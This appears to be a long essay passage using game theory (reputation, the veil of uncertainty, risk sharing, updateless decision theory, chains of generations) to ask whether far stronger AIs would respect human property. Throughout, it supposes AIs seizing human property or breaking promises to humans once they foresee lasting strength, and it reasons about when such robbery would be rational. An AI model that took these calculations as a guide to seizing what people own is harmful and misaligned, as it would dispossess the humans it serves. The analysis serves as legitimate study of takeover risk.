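### When nobody is in doubt

If the farmers are certain that the neighbour is selfish, the formula never holds and nobody stores any grain. The neighbour then earns nothing, but over a very long series it would earn about 4 per dealing if the farmers saw any chance, however small, that it was honest.

Each farmer knowing the truth is not enough to cause this collapse. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that reputation can still work when everyone knows what the chain store is like, as long as they are not sure that the others know. The store may then fight to keep up appearances, and its rivals, expecting this, stay out. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) describe a case in which one player pretends to be the sort that always returns cooperation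 for cooperation. The other sees through this but acts as if deceived, because both do better that way. The pretence can last until near the end of the game. They also prove that both players defect from the moment the pretender's selfishness becomes common knowledge.

Whether complete foresight includes knowing a neighbour's character depends partly on how foresight is defined. In the formal models, chance picks the neighbour's character before the first dealing, so an agent that knew every move of nature would know it. But this is mostly a mathematical convenience. Greed is a trait rather than an event, and someone could foresee every flood for a century without knowing whether the neighbour is greedy. Agents would need to learn each other's characters some other way, such as through long acquaintance or direct inspection of each other's minds.

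People also use the word "reputation" for a mechanism that doesn't depend on doubt about character. Farmers could refuse to deal with a neighbour who has stolen before, even if they always knew it was selfish. This is the earlier argument from repeated dealings, except that a thief loses more trading partners, and it still works only if the dealings never end. In the farming game, a neighbour with a discount factor of 0.5 would rob a single farmer, because it gains 6 and loses later trade worth only 3. If robbing one farmer made four of them plant only a corner, the neighbour would lose at least 12, so it wouldn't rob any of them. But a neighbour strong enough to rob all four on the same night would gain 24, so the shared punishment would no longer deter it.

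### How long a good name lasts

When dealings never end, the folk theorem allows both respect for property and permanent theft. Doubt about a player's character can rule out some of these outcomes. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) consider a long-lived player and the fixed plan it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough and others see any positive chance that it will always follow this plan, then in every equilibrium it earns at least nearly as much as it would by committing to the plan.

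Suppose that each spring the neighbour decides whether to raise a raiding party, while a new farmer decides how much to plant. The farmer plants the whole field if they think a raid is less than 50% likely. Each time a farmer thinks a raid is at least 50% likely and none comes, observers at least double their estimate of the chance that the neighbour never raids. Starting from 1%, that estimate reaches 64% after six doublings. A neighbour that never raids therefore meets at most six farmers who plant less than the whole field, and if it is patient, six poor seasons hardly matter to it.

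The barn is a harder case, because a farmer who keeps the grain at home never finds out whether the neighbour would have returned it. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when the players do not move at the same time, since different plans may then look alike to observers.

The theorem also guarantees the strong agent's earnings, but it does not guarantee that the owner keeps their property. In the taxation example, where the farmer grew less the more the neighbour took, the neighbour would most like to be known for taking half of every crop. If farmers thought a neighbour might always do this, a patient neighbour could build a reputation for reliably stealing half of what they grew.

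An agent whose circumstances change may prefer to be known for keeping its word. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that announces to each new customer what it will do, and customers know whether it kept its word in the past. Customers may come to believe that only a cheat would promise good work. An honest firm then avoids promising it, so customers never see evidence against their belief, and the firm can earn as little as it would with no reputation.

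A little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do removes this trap. A contractor may be too ill to do good work one day and forced to do it by an inspection on another. An honest contractor will therefore make each possible announcement from time to time, so customers can't treat any of them as proof of cheating. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm then does well in every equilibrium. If everyone foresaw the illnesses and inspections, this protection would seem to disappear, and an honest agent could again be stuck with customers who distrust its promises.

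Foresight can also help reputations last. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies agents whose conduct others observe only through noisy signals. Suppose some grain in the barn always spoils, and the neighbour can secretly take a sack and blame the damp. Once farmers have formed a firm opinion of the neighbour, one missing sack barely changes it, so the neighbour has little reason not to take one. But after many missing sacks, the farmers eventually learn the truth. Cripps and colleagues prove that a selfish agent cannot forever keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest in a single dealing. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which concerns average earnings counted from the start, because the reputation may fade only after a very long time.

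If farmers can see exactly what the neighbour does, the reputation can last forever, since one stolen sack gives the neighbour away. Shared foresight would protect property in this way if the farmers all knew how much grain the damp would spoil, because a thief could not blame the damp for missing grain. However, Cripps and colleagues suggest that when actions are seen imperfectly, a reputation lasts only if new doubts about character keep arising, for instance because a new ruler of unknown character may take over. Agents who knew the character of every future ruler would not have that doubt.

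A strong agent may also be able to destroy evidence of its past actions. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a long-lived player can erase actions from its record at a small loss to itself, though an honest player never does. If a dishonest player's expected life is long enough, it earns hardly more than the lowest payoff others could force on it, however patient it is.

### Borrowers who can save

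Governments that borrow abroad are a natural test of reputation, because lenders cannot easily seize a country's assets. The usual explanation for repayment is that governments want to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that under fairly general conditions this motive is not enough to make a small country repay, and that lenders need direct sanctions against a government that defaults.

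Their argument depends on what else the country can do with the money. Suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years. It borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in the next good one. In a good year it could refuse to repay, put 10 of the 11 in a foreign bank, and withdraw it when the harvest fails. If it then saves 10 in every good year, it still has 10 to spend in each bad year and is better off by 1 in each good year, even if the bank pays no interest. Losing its reputation with lenders does not hurt it, because it no longer needs to borrow.

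A country that foresees its harvests needs only an ordinary savings account, because it knows exactly how much to put aside. If harvests were uncertain, it would need something closer to insurance, with payments that depended on the weather. Foresight therefore strengthens the argument against reputation here.

The country does need a bank that will honor its deposits even after it has cheated its lenders. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, accept that reputation cannot support borrowing if a country can save regardless of its past conduct, because good relations with bankers then bring it only temporary benefits. But the country may have other relationships that depend on trust and bring lasting benefits. If a default damages those too, reputation can support a large amount of borrowing.

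An agent deciding whether to rob an owner has to consider more than what that owner could offer it later. If the agent can store what it takes and live off it, the owner's future goodwill may be worth little. The deterrent then has to come from what everyone else learns about the robber.

### What robbing the weak tells the strong

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI that robbed humans would lose little standing with other AIs. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief. In the same way, they say, an AI could reliably respect the property of other AIs while taking ours, and the others would see no contradiction.

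Another part of the supplement, *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, cites the treaties that Europeans made with Native Americans and broke once the tribes could no longer resist. Other governments kept signing treaties with the United States, so breaking its promises to a weak people did not ruin its reputation with powerful states.

How much an observer can learn from such conduct depends on how common it is among agents that can otherwise be trusted. Suppose an AI observer thinks an unfamiliar AI may respect everyone's property, take only from humans, or take from anyone it can beat. The observer worries only about the last possibility, which it initially considers 5% likely in both rows of the table. It then sees the other AI rob humans, which rules out the first possibility.

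| Respect for human property | Respects everyone | Takes from humans only | Takes from anyone it can beat | Chance of the last after the robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| Rare | 1% | 94% | 5% | 5.1% |

Where respect for human property is rare, an observer learns almost nothing about an AI from seeing it rob humans. The same is true of eating eggs, since nearly everyone does it, including people who would never rob a neighbour. Where respect for human property is common, the observer's estimate of the danger of dealing with this AI doubles, which might lose it some partners. So the first AI to rob humans may lose partners over it when the hundredth does not. Each unpunished robbery also makes the next one less informative.

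The hen example also assumes that the observer already knows the rule. The hen lives in the man's barn, and everyone agrees that its eggs are his. If you saw a stranger leaving a barn at night with a basket of eggs, you would be less sure whether the eggs were his. An AI that seizes a human's factory might be following a rule that allows taking from humans, or one that allows taking from anyone too weak to resist. A weaker AI is safe only under the first rule, and it has no easy way to tell which one the other AI is following. Hobbes made a related complaint about people who kept their agreements with everyone except heretics. He argued that a fault serious enough to cancel an agreement should have stopped them from making it.

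*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats customers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one. A mechanic who watches the dealer cheat someone else has no reason to worry. But a customer who knows only a little about engines cannot be sure which treatment to expect, and many AIs may be in that position.

The strong agent could announce its exception in advance. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, customers care whether the firm did what it announced. An AI that openly said it would take from humans but never from AIs, and then kept to that, would have a perfect record of honesty. But if it had promised humans to leave their property alone, other AIs that relied on its promises would see it break one. On this argument, property that rests on explicit agreements is a little safer than property that an AI has merely left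 alone so far.

The argument from reputation assumes that observers are unsure what kind of agent they are watching. If the strong agents knew each other's characters completely, they would already know whom each one was willing to rob, and they would learn nothing from seeing one rob humans. So I think Yudkowsky and Soares are right about such agents. But if agents foresee every shock and still have to guess at each other's motives, an AI would run some risk by robbing us, though perhaps a small one.

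### Why Salib prefers legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights so that they can trade with humans. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked Salib whether reputation could enable that trade instead. Filan pointed out that most purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit, yet companies still deliver, partly because an angry customer can complain in public.

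Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but thought that reputation builds on law. He asked Filan to imagine Apple without any legal rights. It could not enforce a large contract, and it could do nothing if the people with its bank passwords emptied its accounts. An AI is in that position today. If OpenAI's chief executive took all the coins in a future model's digital wallet, the law would treat them as already his.

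Some commerce exists without law. Salib mentioned Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, which describes some examples, but these tend to be small, close communities where the same people repeatedly make small deals with each other. Reputation is less effective between strangers or when large sums are involved. Someone in Houston who pays $6,000 for a backup battery from an unknown seller on Amazon relies on the seller's ratings, but also on being able to sue. Filan put the reliability of his own informal arrangements at about 80%, which is fine for social events but too low for building a large company.

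Salib's claim that reputation works best among people who know each other is compatible with the models, in which reputation fails once people know each other completely. Ellickson's communities rely largely on repeated dealings, so people there can punish a cheat even if they already knew his character. Foresight would weaken this protection if people could tell which deal would be their last, but a strong enough court could still enforce that deal.

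## Not knowing whether one will be strong or weak

A court can protect property only while the people who could overpower it tolerate it. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) give a selfish reason to tolerate it. People choose a group's rules before they know which disputes will come up or whether they will be on the winning or losing side of each one, so they gain nothing by writing rules that favour one side. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who settle the rules of a game before anyone knows which rule will help whom.

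Each person weighs two risks when choosing how many members must agree to a decision. If a few members are enough, they can easily impose losses on everyone else. If nearly everyone has to agree, bargaining becomes slow and expensive, because anyone can hold out for a better deal. For most public business, people would accept a rule somewhere in between. For decisions that change or confiscate property, the possible losses are so large that they would want near-unanimity.

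### Real and imagined ignorance

Economists call this actual ignorance of one's own future position the *veil of uncertainty*. Some philosophers and economists imagine the ignorance instead. In the 1950s John Harsanyi asked which society a person would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up as anyone in it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their own class and talents. Rawls's veil makes the choice fair by removing the knowledge people would need to rig the rules, whereas Buchanan relies on their real uncertainty about the future (Liberty Fund, 2013).

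A rich man who foresees that he will always be rich can still ask what he would want if he didn't know this, but the answer gives him a reason to act only if he cares about fairness. Behind the veil of uncertainty, where people really don't know their future, even a selfish person has a reason to act, but foresight removes that uncertainty.

Buchanan and Tullock were not worried about this. To profit from a biased constitution, they say, someone would need, among other things, to forecast which issues will arise and how each would turn out under different rules. Even a dictator who wrote the rules alone would have to be "almost omniscient" to be sure of gaining. This is reassuring when human politicians write the rules, but agents who foresee every shock could fairly be called almost omniscient.

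Agents who can foresee every shock would still need everyone's consent to a biased constitution, and the likely losers would refuse. But the likely winners would refuse a fair one, and they can do without a constitution if they are strong enough. Buchanan and Tullock accept that members of a dominant group would never, on purely economic grounds, give weaker people an equal part in government. They conclude that their theory has little relevance to a society permanently and predictably divided in this way, although enough movement between the groups can make it relevant again.

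### One loser in ten

Suppose ten equal agents each own property worth 100. One will soon become weak, and the other nine could then take 90 from it. The seizure would destroy a third of that, so the nine would share 60 and gain 6.67 each.

Before anyone knows who the weak agent will be, each expects to lose 3 if such seizures happen (0.1 × −90 + 0.9 × 6.67). All ten would therefore vote for a rule that protects property. Once they know who it is, nine gain from seizure and one loses.

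An agent can change its vote without being certain of its position, because it prefers seizure once it puts its chance of becoming weak below about 6.9%. Suppose a forecast narrows the candidates to five. Each of those five now expects to lose 12.67 from seizure, while the other five know they are safe and expect to gain 6.67 each. The five at risk can still get a unanimous agreement, but they have to pay the others at least 6.67 each to sign, for protection that was free before the forecast.

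When the forecast names a single victim, that agent has to pay for everything. The other nine will accept any total above 60, which is all they would get by force, and the victim will pay up to 90. The table's figure of 75 is an assumed settlement.

| | The weak agent | Each of the other nine | Average for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone respects the property | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The nine seize it | −90 | +6.67 | −3 |
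| The weak agent pays 75 | −75 | +8.33 | 0 |

Foresight has turned insurance into *tribute*, a payment a weak agent makes to avoid having more taken. Nothing is wasted, but the weak agent has lost three-quarters of what it owned. It still isn't safe, because it has 25 left and the nine are still stronger. They need some other reason to stop, such as future dealings with it.

The last column raises a more awkward problem for the veil of uncertainty. If the agents expect to bargain this well, each expects to lose nothing on average, even before they know who will be weak. Agents who do not mind risk would then have no reason to vote for property rights, because they wanted only to avoid the waste, and good bargaining does that without protecting anyone.

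Agents who dislike risk would still vote for protection. If an agent's satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth, it would give up about 2.6 of its 100 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of having to pay 75. So among agents who coordinate very well, not knowing who will be weak protects property only to the extent that they dislike risk, and only until they find out.

### News that arrives too early

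Economists call the loss of insurance through news the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) considers people who trade claims on future harvests without knowing which of two possible states of the world will occur. If someone announces the state before they trade, people who own claims on that state become richer and the rest poorer. Nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Hirshleifer shows that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

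Suppose hail will destroy one of two farmers' crops, each worth 10, and is equally likely to hit either. If the farmers agree to split the surviving crop, each is sure of 5. But if they first hear on the radio which crop will be hit, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so before the broadcast each faces an even chance of 10 or nothing.

The same announcement does no harm once the farmers have a binding agreement, and it might even help, because the unlucky farmer could harvest early. Hirshleifer's result is strongest when people can only exchange what they already have. When they can also change what they produce, the gain from better decisions may outweigh the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model and works out when even free, accurate public information leaves people worse off.

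If the news is private, however, someone who knows which state will occur can sell claims on the other state to people who don't realise they are worthless. Similarly, if one of ten agents will become weak and only that agent knows it, it can sign a mutual protection agreement with the other nine, who each still see a one-in-ten risk to themselves, as long as it doesn't seem too eager.

Signing the agreement before the news arrives would be a remedy only if the agents then kept to it. Hirshleifer's traders operate in perfect markets where everyone honours their contracts. The ten agents have no such market and face a commitment problem, since nine of them will want to break the agreement once they know they are strong.

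A deposit might bind them. Suppose it takes all nine to overpower the tenth, and all ten have each left 10 with a third party, which anyone who joins a seizure forfeits. None of them would then give up 10 to gain 6.67. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow*, finds that holding back part of a person's income in this way can make insurance work much better when people are free to walk away, in some cases as well as if they could not leave. The agents would need to make the deposit before the news arrived, and the third party would have to be safe from all nine acting together.

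### Sharing with someone who can walk away

People without contracts or deposits can still insure each other if their fortunes keep changing. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studies two people who receive uncertain harvests every year. They know everything about each other's harvests but cannot make binding promises. The person with more food gives some away because they are sure to run short again and will then want a gift in return. Anyone who refuses to give gets no more gifts. As with the strong agent's restraint in repeated dealings, at every date the giver must gain at least as much from future sharing as they give up then.

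A later article, Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), shows that sufficiently patient people end up sharing all their risk, while less patient people always share only part of it. Real villagers seem to share only part. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, start from evidence that villagers eat less when their own income falls, which would not happen if they shared all their risk. They try to explain this partial sharing by the villagers' freedom to leave the arrangement.

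Foresight can help or hurt, depending on the pattern of harvests. Suppose there is one unit of food a year, which goes entirely to one of the two people, and satisfaction is again the square root of what a person gets. Half the food then gives 0.71 times as much satisfaction as all of it. If a coin toss decides each year who gets the food, equal sharing requires a discount factor of at least 0.59. If the two people know that they will take turns, 0.41 is enough, because whoever has plenty this year will have nothing next year and so has a strong reason to share now.

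But a coin can also land the same way many times in a row. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lucky person gives up 0.29 by sharing today and expects future sharing to be worth 1.86, so they will share if nobody can see ahead. If they foresee that the next five years will also be good, the value of future sharing drops to 0.02, and they will refuse to give away half. The two might still agree on smaller gifts. In this example, some giving can survive even complete foresight, because a little food is worth far more to a starving person than to a well-fed one.

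*Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) considers less complete foresight. In its model, people receive imperfect public and private signals about next year's income and can leave the insurance scheme at any time. The difficulty is keeping people who are doing well now, especially those with good news about next year. More accurate private signals always make things worse, because the scheme has to offer everyone enough to keep whoever secretly has the best prospects.

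More accurate public signals also do harm if people know little privately, but they help if the private signals are accurate enough. Bad public news makes a rich person more willing to contribute, and this gain can exceed the extra the scheme must leave to rich people with good public news. In one of the paper's examples, the two effects roughly cancel when the private signals are right 70% of the time.

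This suggests that agents who already foresee their own fortunes could gain by sharing what they know. It is less reassuring about foresight in general, because the public signals help by reducing the damage that private signals have done.

These models also assume that people who leave do so alone. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, calls this inconsistent, because it assumes that a whole group can coordinate but that the members who want to leave cannot. The nine strong agents could abandon the tenth and go on insuring each other, which makes leaving much more attractive.

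### Taking turns in power

The same reasoning applies if the two people take turns at being able to seize the harvest. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, study two parties that divide a fixed amount in every period. Power passes between them by chance, and the party in power has the final say over the division. That party may still leave the other a share, because it expects to be out of power later and wants the same treatment then.

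This kind of restraint does not depend on ignorance. A party that knows exactly when it will lose power also knows exactly when it will need the other party's restraint. With equal shares, square-root satisfaction and a discount factor of 0.9, two parties that alternate in power for equal terms of known length will keep the bargain if those terms last no more than eight periods. If a term has the same chance of ending in every period, the bargain holds for terms that average up to about 12.7 periods. Foresight makes the bargain harder to keep in this example because a party that has just begun a long, fixed term knows it will stay in power for many periods, while one that might lose power next period has to be careful immediately.

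When equal shares are out of reach, the parties can agree on unequal ones. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it was even stronger earlier in the same spell in power. A party at its peak will accept a compromise only if it gets a lot in return, and part of that can be a larger share later, after it has weakened. In the article, supermajority rules can also reduce compromise, even though they are meant to restrain whoever is in power. One possible reason is that these rules also limit how severely a rival can retaliate against a party that breaks the bargain.

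More frequent changes of power make restraint easier. In *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009) find that groups can sustain fully efficient bargains in more cases when the group in power is less likely to stay there. This contradicts the common view that a stable ruling group governs best. It also seems to conflict with Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to last will protect future harvests, but Olson's ruler protects them in order to tax them, and the ruler's subjects never take power.

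For the bargain to hold, whoever is in power must not be able to use up what its rival would control next. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* studies parties that avoid overspending as long as they expect the next government to do the same. Strong competition supports this restraint if each government can spend only its own budget. But if a government can borrow, competition can destroy the restraint, because the party in power can spend money that its successor would have controlled. A strong agent that could use its temporary strength to become permanently stronger would have an even better reason to break the bargain.

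The starting point may matter too. In *On Dynamic Compromise*, Bowen and Zahran ask what stops a majority in a legislature from taking everything from the minority. In their model, a compromise that includes more people than the majority needs can last only if the initial division is not too unequal.

If both parties know that one of them will take power at a particular time, say period 30, and keep it forever, sharing unravels from the start, as property did in the farming game. Human owners would be in this position if everyone expected AIs to become permanently stronger than people, unless the AIs expected newer systems to make them obsolete in turn.

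### Courts as insurance

In 1994 the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer offered a similar explanation for why governments that could control their courts sometimes leave them independent. The more a party expects to lose elections, the more it wants judges who will not simply obey its successor. Ramseyer contrasted the United States with Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed almost without interruption from 1955 to 1993 and, he argued, controlled judges by influencing their careers. Other scholars of Japan doubt that the party had so much influence over judges.

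In 2003, Tom Ginsburg extended this *insurance theory* to new democracies, with Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia as his main cases. A party that dominated the drafting of the constitution, as in Taiwan, had little reason to create a strong constitutional court. In South Korea in 1987, several political leaders of similar strength each had reason to fear defeat, and the country got a stronger court.

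In the same year Matthew Stephenson set out a formal model in which parties obey court rulings against them so that their rivals will do the same later. They keep obeying if they compete closely enough, care enough about the future and dislike risk, and if the judges do not stray too far from what either side can accept. This is closer to taking turns in power than to a single choice behind a veil, because each government has to decide again whether to obey.

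F. Andrew Hanssen tested the theory on American states in *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?* (2004). In some states, judges have to run against rivals in partisan elections to keep their jobs, while in others voters only decide whether a sitting judge should stay, which gives the parties less influence over the courts. Hanssen found that states where the parties competed more closely and disagreed more about policy tended to have procedures that made judges more independent.

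His result supports the idea that parties protect courts when they may need them, but it cannot show whether they must also be unsure who will win. Close competition makes the next election hard to predict, and it also makes both parties confident that they will lose some election before long. Complete foresight would remove the uncertainty, but the parties would still have a reason to protect courts because they would expect to lose eventually.

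A party that seeks insurance only after it knows it has lost may not get it. After the Federalists lost the elections of 1800, they created sixteen new circuit judgeships before leaving office in 1801, and President John Adams filled them with his supporters. The incoming Republicans abolished the posts the following year. The Federalists knew what protection they needed, but the Republicans, having already won, had no reason to grant it.

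### Choosing as if one did not know

Some decision theorists would reply that a rational agent should keep to the bargain even after it learns that it is strong. Their standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in 2009. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The predictor truthfully tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

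Paying loses you $100 and seems to bring nothing in return. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so you would have liked to commit to it. The same year, Wei Dai proposed the idea of an *updateless* agent, which pays without any prior commitment. It chooses the policy that looked best according to its original beliefs and keeps to it after learning the outcome.

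Updateless agents could choose as if they did not know who would be weak, even after foreseeing it. Suppose all ten agents reason in the same way and know that they do. Each sees that, before anyone knew who would be weak, a policy of seizing the weak agent's property had an expected value of −3 and a policy of respecting it had an expected value of 0. The nine strong agents therefore leave the tenth alone, although each could now gain 6.67 by seizing its property.

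Nesov's example relies mainly on the predictor, and the ten agents need a substitute for it. If only one of them is updateless, it gives up 6.67 by holding back whenever it is strong, and the others still rob it when it is weak. Restraint makes sense only if the others' restraint depends on its own, either because they all follow the same reasoning or because they can predict each other. Even then, risk-neutral agents would be indifferent between restraint and demanding tribute, since both policies were worth 0 at the start.

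The answer depends heavily on which original beliefs the agent uses. If those beliefs gave it less than a 6.9% chance of being the weak one, the updateless policy is to seize. An agent that had foreseen every shock from the beginning would have no earlier ignorance to return to. Defenders of the theory can go back further by treating even facts the agent could have worked out for itself as once uncertain, much as most people would bet on an unknown digit of π. But they need a reason for going back exactly that far. If an AI has to go back to a point where it might have turned out to be a human, its reasoning closely resembles Harsanyi's imagined lottery, and a selfish AI can question why it should reason that way.

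Updatelessness about the future is easier to defend. An agent that does not yet know whether it will be strong can gain by making itself updateless now, if others will be able to tell that it has. But this gives it no reason to honour bargains about questions that were already settled when it made the change. So an AI that was already stronger than humans when it could first choose how to reason would gain nothing from this kind of bargain with them.

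The weak must also have been parties to the bargain. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor would have paid if the coin had landed heads. An AI that spares human property is in a similar position only if humans would have spared the AI's property if they had been the strong ones, because they correctly predicted that the AI would spare theirs if it were strong.

This is a special case of *acausal* coordination, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by each working out what the other would do. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan describes two people in different galaxies who each do something the other values, because each concludes that the other will reciprocate if and only if they do it themselves. Assadi, who argues for giving AIs property rights, accepts this where each knows enough to simulate the other. He rejects coordination with beings one knows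 nothing about, since anyone can invent a being with any preferences and would then have to trade with it.

Filan answers that some beings are much more likely to exist than others. Other civilisations probably arose through something like biological evolution, so we can infer a little about what they want, and few would have evolved a desire to punish this sort of cooperation. Assadi considers this a very weak constraint on what they want. His objection is weaker for humans and the AIs they build, because an AI could learn a lot about the people it might rob.

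Assadi also thinks humans could take part in coordination through simulation, either as digital copies of human brains or through models trained on human data. Either would help an AI predict humans, but the bargain also requires humans to predict the AI. If people would have treated an AI the same way whatever its policy towards them, it could not have gained anything from restraint, however accurately it simulated them.

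## The fear of being next

An AI will never be human, but newer AIs may well overtake it. It would then be in the same position as the humans it overtook, with savings it cannot defend and no useful work to offer. If it expects this to happen, it has a selfish reason to care how the strong treat the weak in the meantime.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi bases a proposal on this fear. His main example is Alaska, where property outside federal hands is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Split among about 340 million other Americans, the property would come to about $3,000 each. Someone who owns $300,000 would lose more than that, on average, if the seizure raised their own chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Assadi thinks the damage would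 be much greater, because everyone would fear being next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing.

The argument needs four premises:

- Each strong agent may later be weak, and will still own something worth taking.
- Robbing today's weak makes it likelier that the strong will rob the weak later.
- The expected loss from that later robbery is larger than the agent's share of today's loot.
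- There is no safe stopping point, meaning no rule for robbing some owners that everyone trusts to protect the rest.

None of these premises requires humans to be useful. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to spare people partly to keep buying their labour, whereas Assadi's humans can live entirely off land and shares. Hanson's argument from shared law also allows for humans who don't work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AIs to taxpayers and humans to pensioners. Americans with six-figure incomes give roughly a fifth of their income to old people. Few would do so voluntarily, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. Patel adds that they might well leave if the tax were 99%. Taxpayers also expect to grow old, which connects the comparison to Assadi's argument. But pensioners can vote, and many of them have children among the taxpayers. A commenter on Patel's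 post objects that groups seem rarely, if ever, to have kept their political power after losing all their economic power.

### How much fear is enough

Suppose an AI would get 5 as its share from robbing humans, expects to own 100 when newer AIs overtake it, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the smallest rise in the AI's own risk of being robbed that would make robbing humans a mistake.

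| Periods until newer AIs overtake it | Value today of the 100 | Rise in risk that outweighs the loot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5.6 percentage points |
| 10 | 34.9 | 14.3 percentage points |
| 20 | 12.2 | 41 percentage points |
| 30 | 4.2 | No rise is enough |

An AI that foresees thirty more periods of strength would rob humans even if it knew others would rob it afterwards, whereas an AI without foresight has to allow for the chance that something stronger will appear next year.

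How much AIs could take from humans matters as much as the date. If humans come to own so little that each AI would gain only 1 by robbing them, a rise of 2.9 points is enough to deter an AI with ten good periods left. Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property whatever we do, because they will earn more and invest it, in which case robbing us would bring them little.

At the start, however, humans own nearly everything and AIs own nothing. In *on owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen imagines a superintelligence that can either keep the universe for itself or hand it to humans and perhaps be replaced later. If the share were 50 instead of 5, an AI with ten good periods left would rob us even if it were certain to lose its 100 later. An AI that owns nothing, and never will, has no fear of robbery. This is the main reason Assadi wants AIs to have wages and property while they are still fairly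 weak.

Foresight could also let an AI spend its wealth before newer AIs took it. Assadi suggests that an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them with the proceeds. If it knew when newer AIs would overtake it, it could spend everything the day before and leave them only paperclips. It would give up the returns from investing for longer, which might be large in a fast-growing economy. But it would then have only those returns to fear losing, and they could be worth much less than the whole 100.

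### A chain of generations

The second premise, that robbery now leads to robbery later, needs a mechanism. One possibility is that later agents deliberately punish robbers.

Suppose each generation of AIs is strong for one period and weak in the next, when it lives on savings worth 10. While strong, it could seize the previous generation's savings and gain 6. Humans are the first weak generation. All the AIs follow one rule, which is to leave an owner alone unless that owner broke the rule when it was strong.

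With a discount factor of 0.9, a strong generation values keeping its own savings next period at 9 today. It could seize only 6 from its elders, so it obeys the rule. If a generation does rob its elders, the next generation can rob it without breaking the rule, and gains by doing so. The threat of being robbed in turn is therefore credible, even though the elders cannot enforce it.

Economists have studied similar chains in which people with limited lives belong to something that lasts for ever. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that members with finite careers can cooperate more in an endless organisation than they would in a single dealing. In an example on the economics blog yyasuda (2005), everyone accepts that people will be selfish in the last three periods of their lives. Younger people still cooperate, because if one of them didn't, cooperation would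 end for the rest of that person's life. Each person can foresee their own end, as the farmer and the neighbour could, but the ends are staggered, so people never all stop cooperating in the same season.

In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle find other equilibria in the same setting. In some, members contribute until a set age and then stop; in others, they shirk at first, contribute for some years, and then shirk again until they die.

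Cremer finds that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. A natural explanation is that they have the most future cooperation to lose. With property, the incentives are reversed. An AI that newer models are about to overtake badly needs others to respect its savings. The newest AI has the least to fear because its weak years are furthest ahead, and unfortunately it is probably also the strongest.

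People do not find these arrangements easily. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), subjects played a simple game of this type and failed to exploit the way it links generations over time. Highly capable AIs would presumably understand the game better, but they could still end up in a chain where every generation robs the one before, because that is also an equilibrium.

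### The last generation

Filan pressed Assadi on the first premise in their conversation on AXRP. Assadi had described an economy with three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from least to most capable. If the others rob humans, he said, the A AIs will see that they could be next. Filan replied that if the A AIs still do useful work, the others gain by keeping them safe, and if they do none, the others will cut them out together with the humans.

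Assadi accepted that the A AIs would probably be useless one day, and argued that this is why they should worry. They will still own what they have saved, so the rule "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is bad for them, as it is for anyone who plans to retire.

Filan concluded that the argument seems to assume AI progress never stops. He could imagine a time when nobody can get any more out of each atom, and AIs built then would never become obsolete.

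If everyone knows which generation will be the last, property rights fail in every generation. The last generation will never be weak, so it takes the savings of the one before. That earlier generation expects to lose its savings however well it behaves, so it robs its own elders while it can. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first AIs, who rob the humans. This holds for any number of generations in between.

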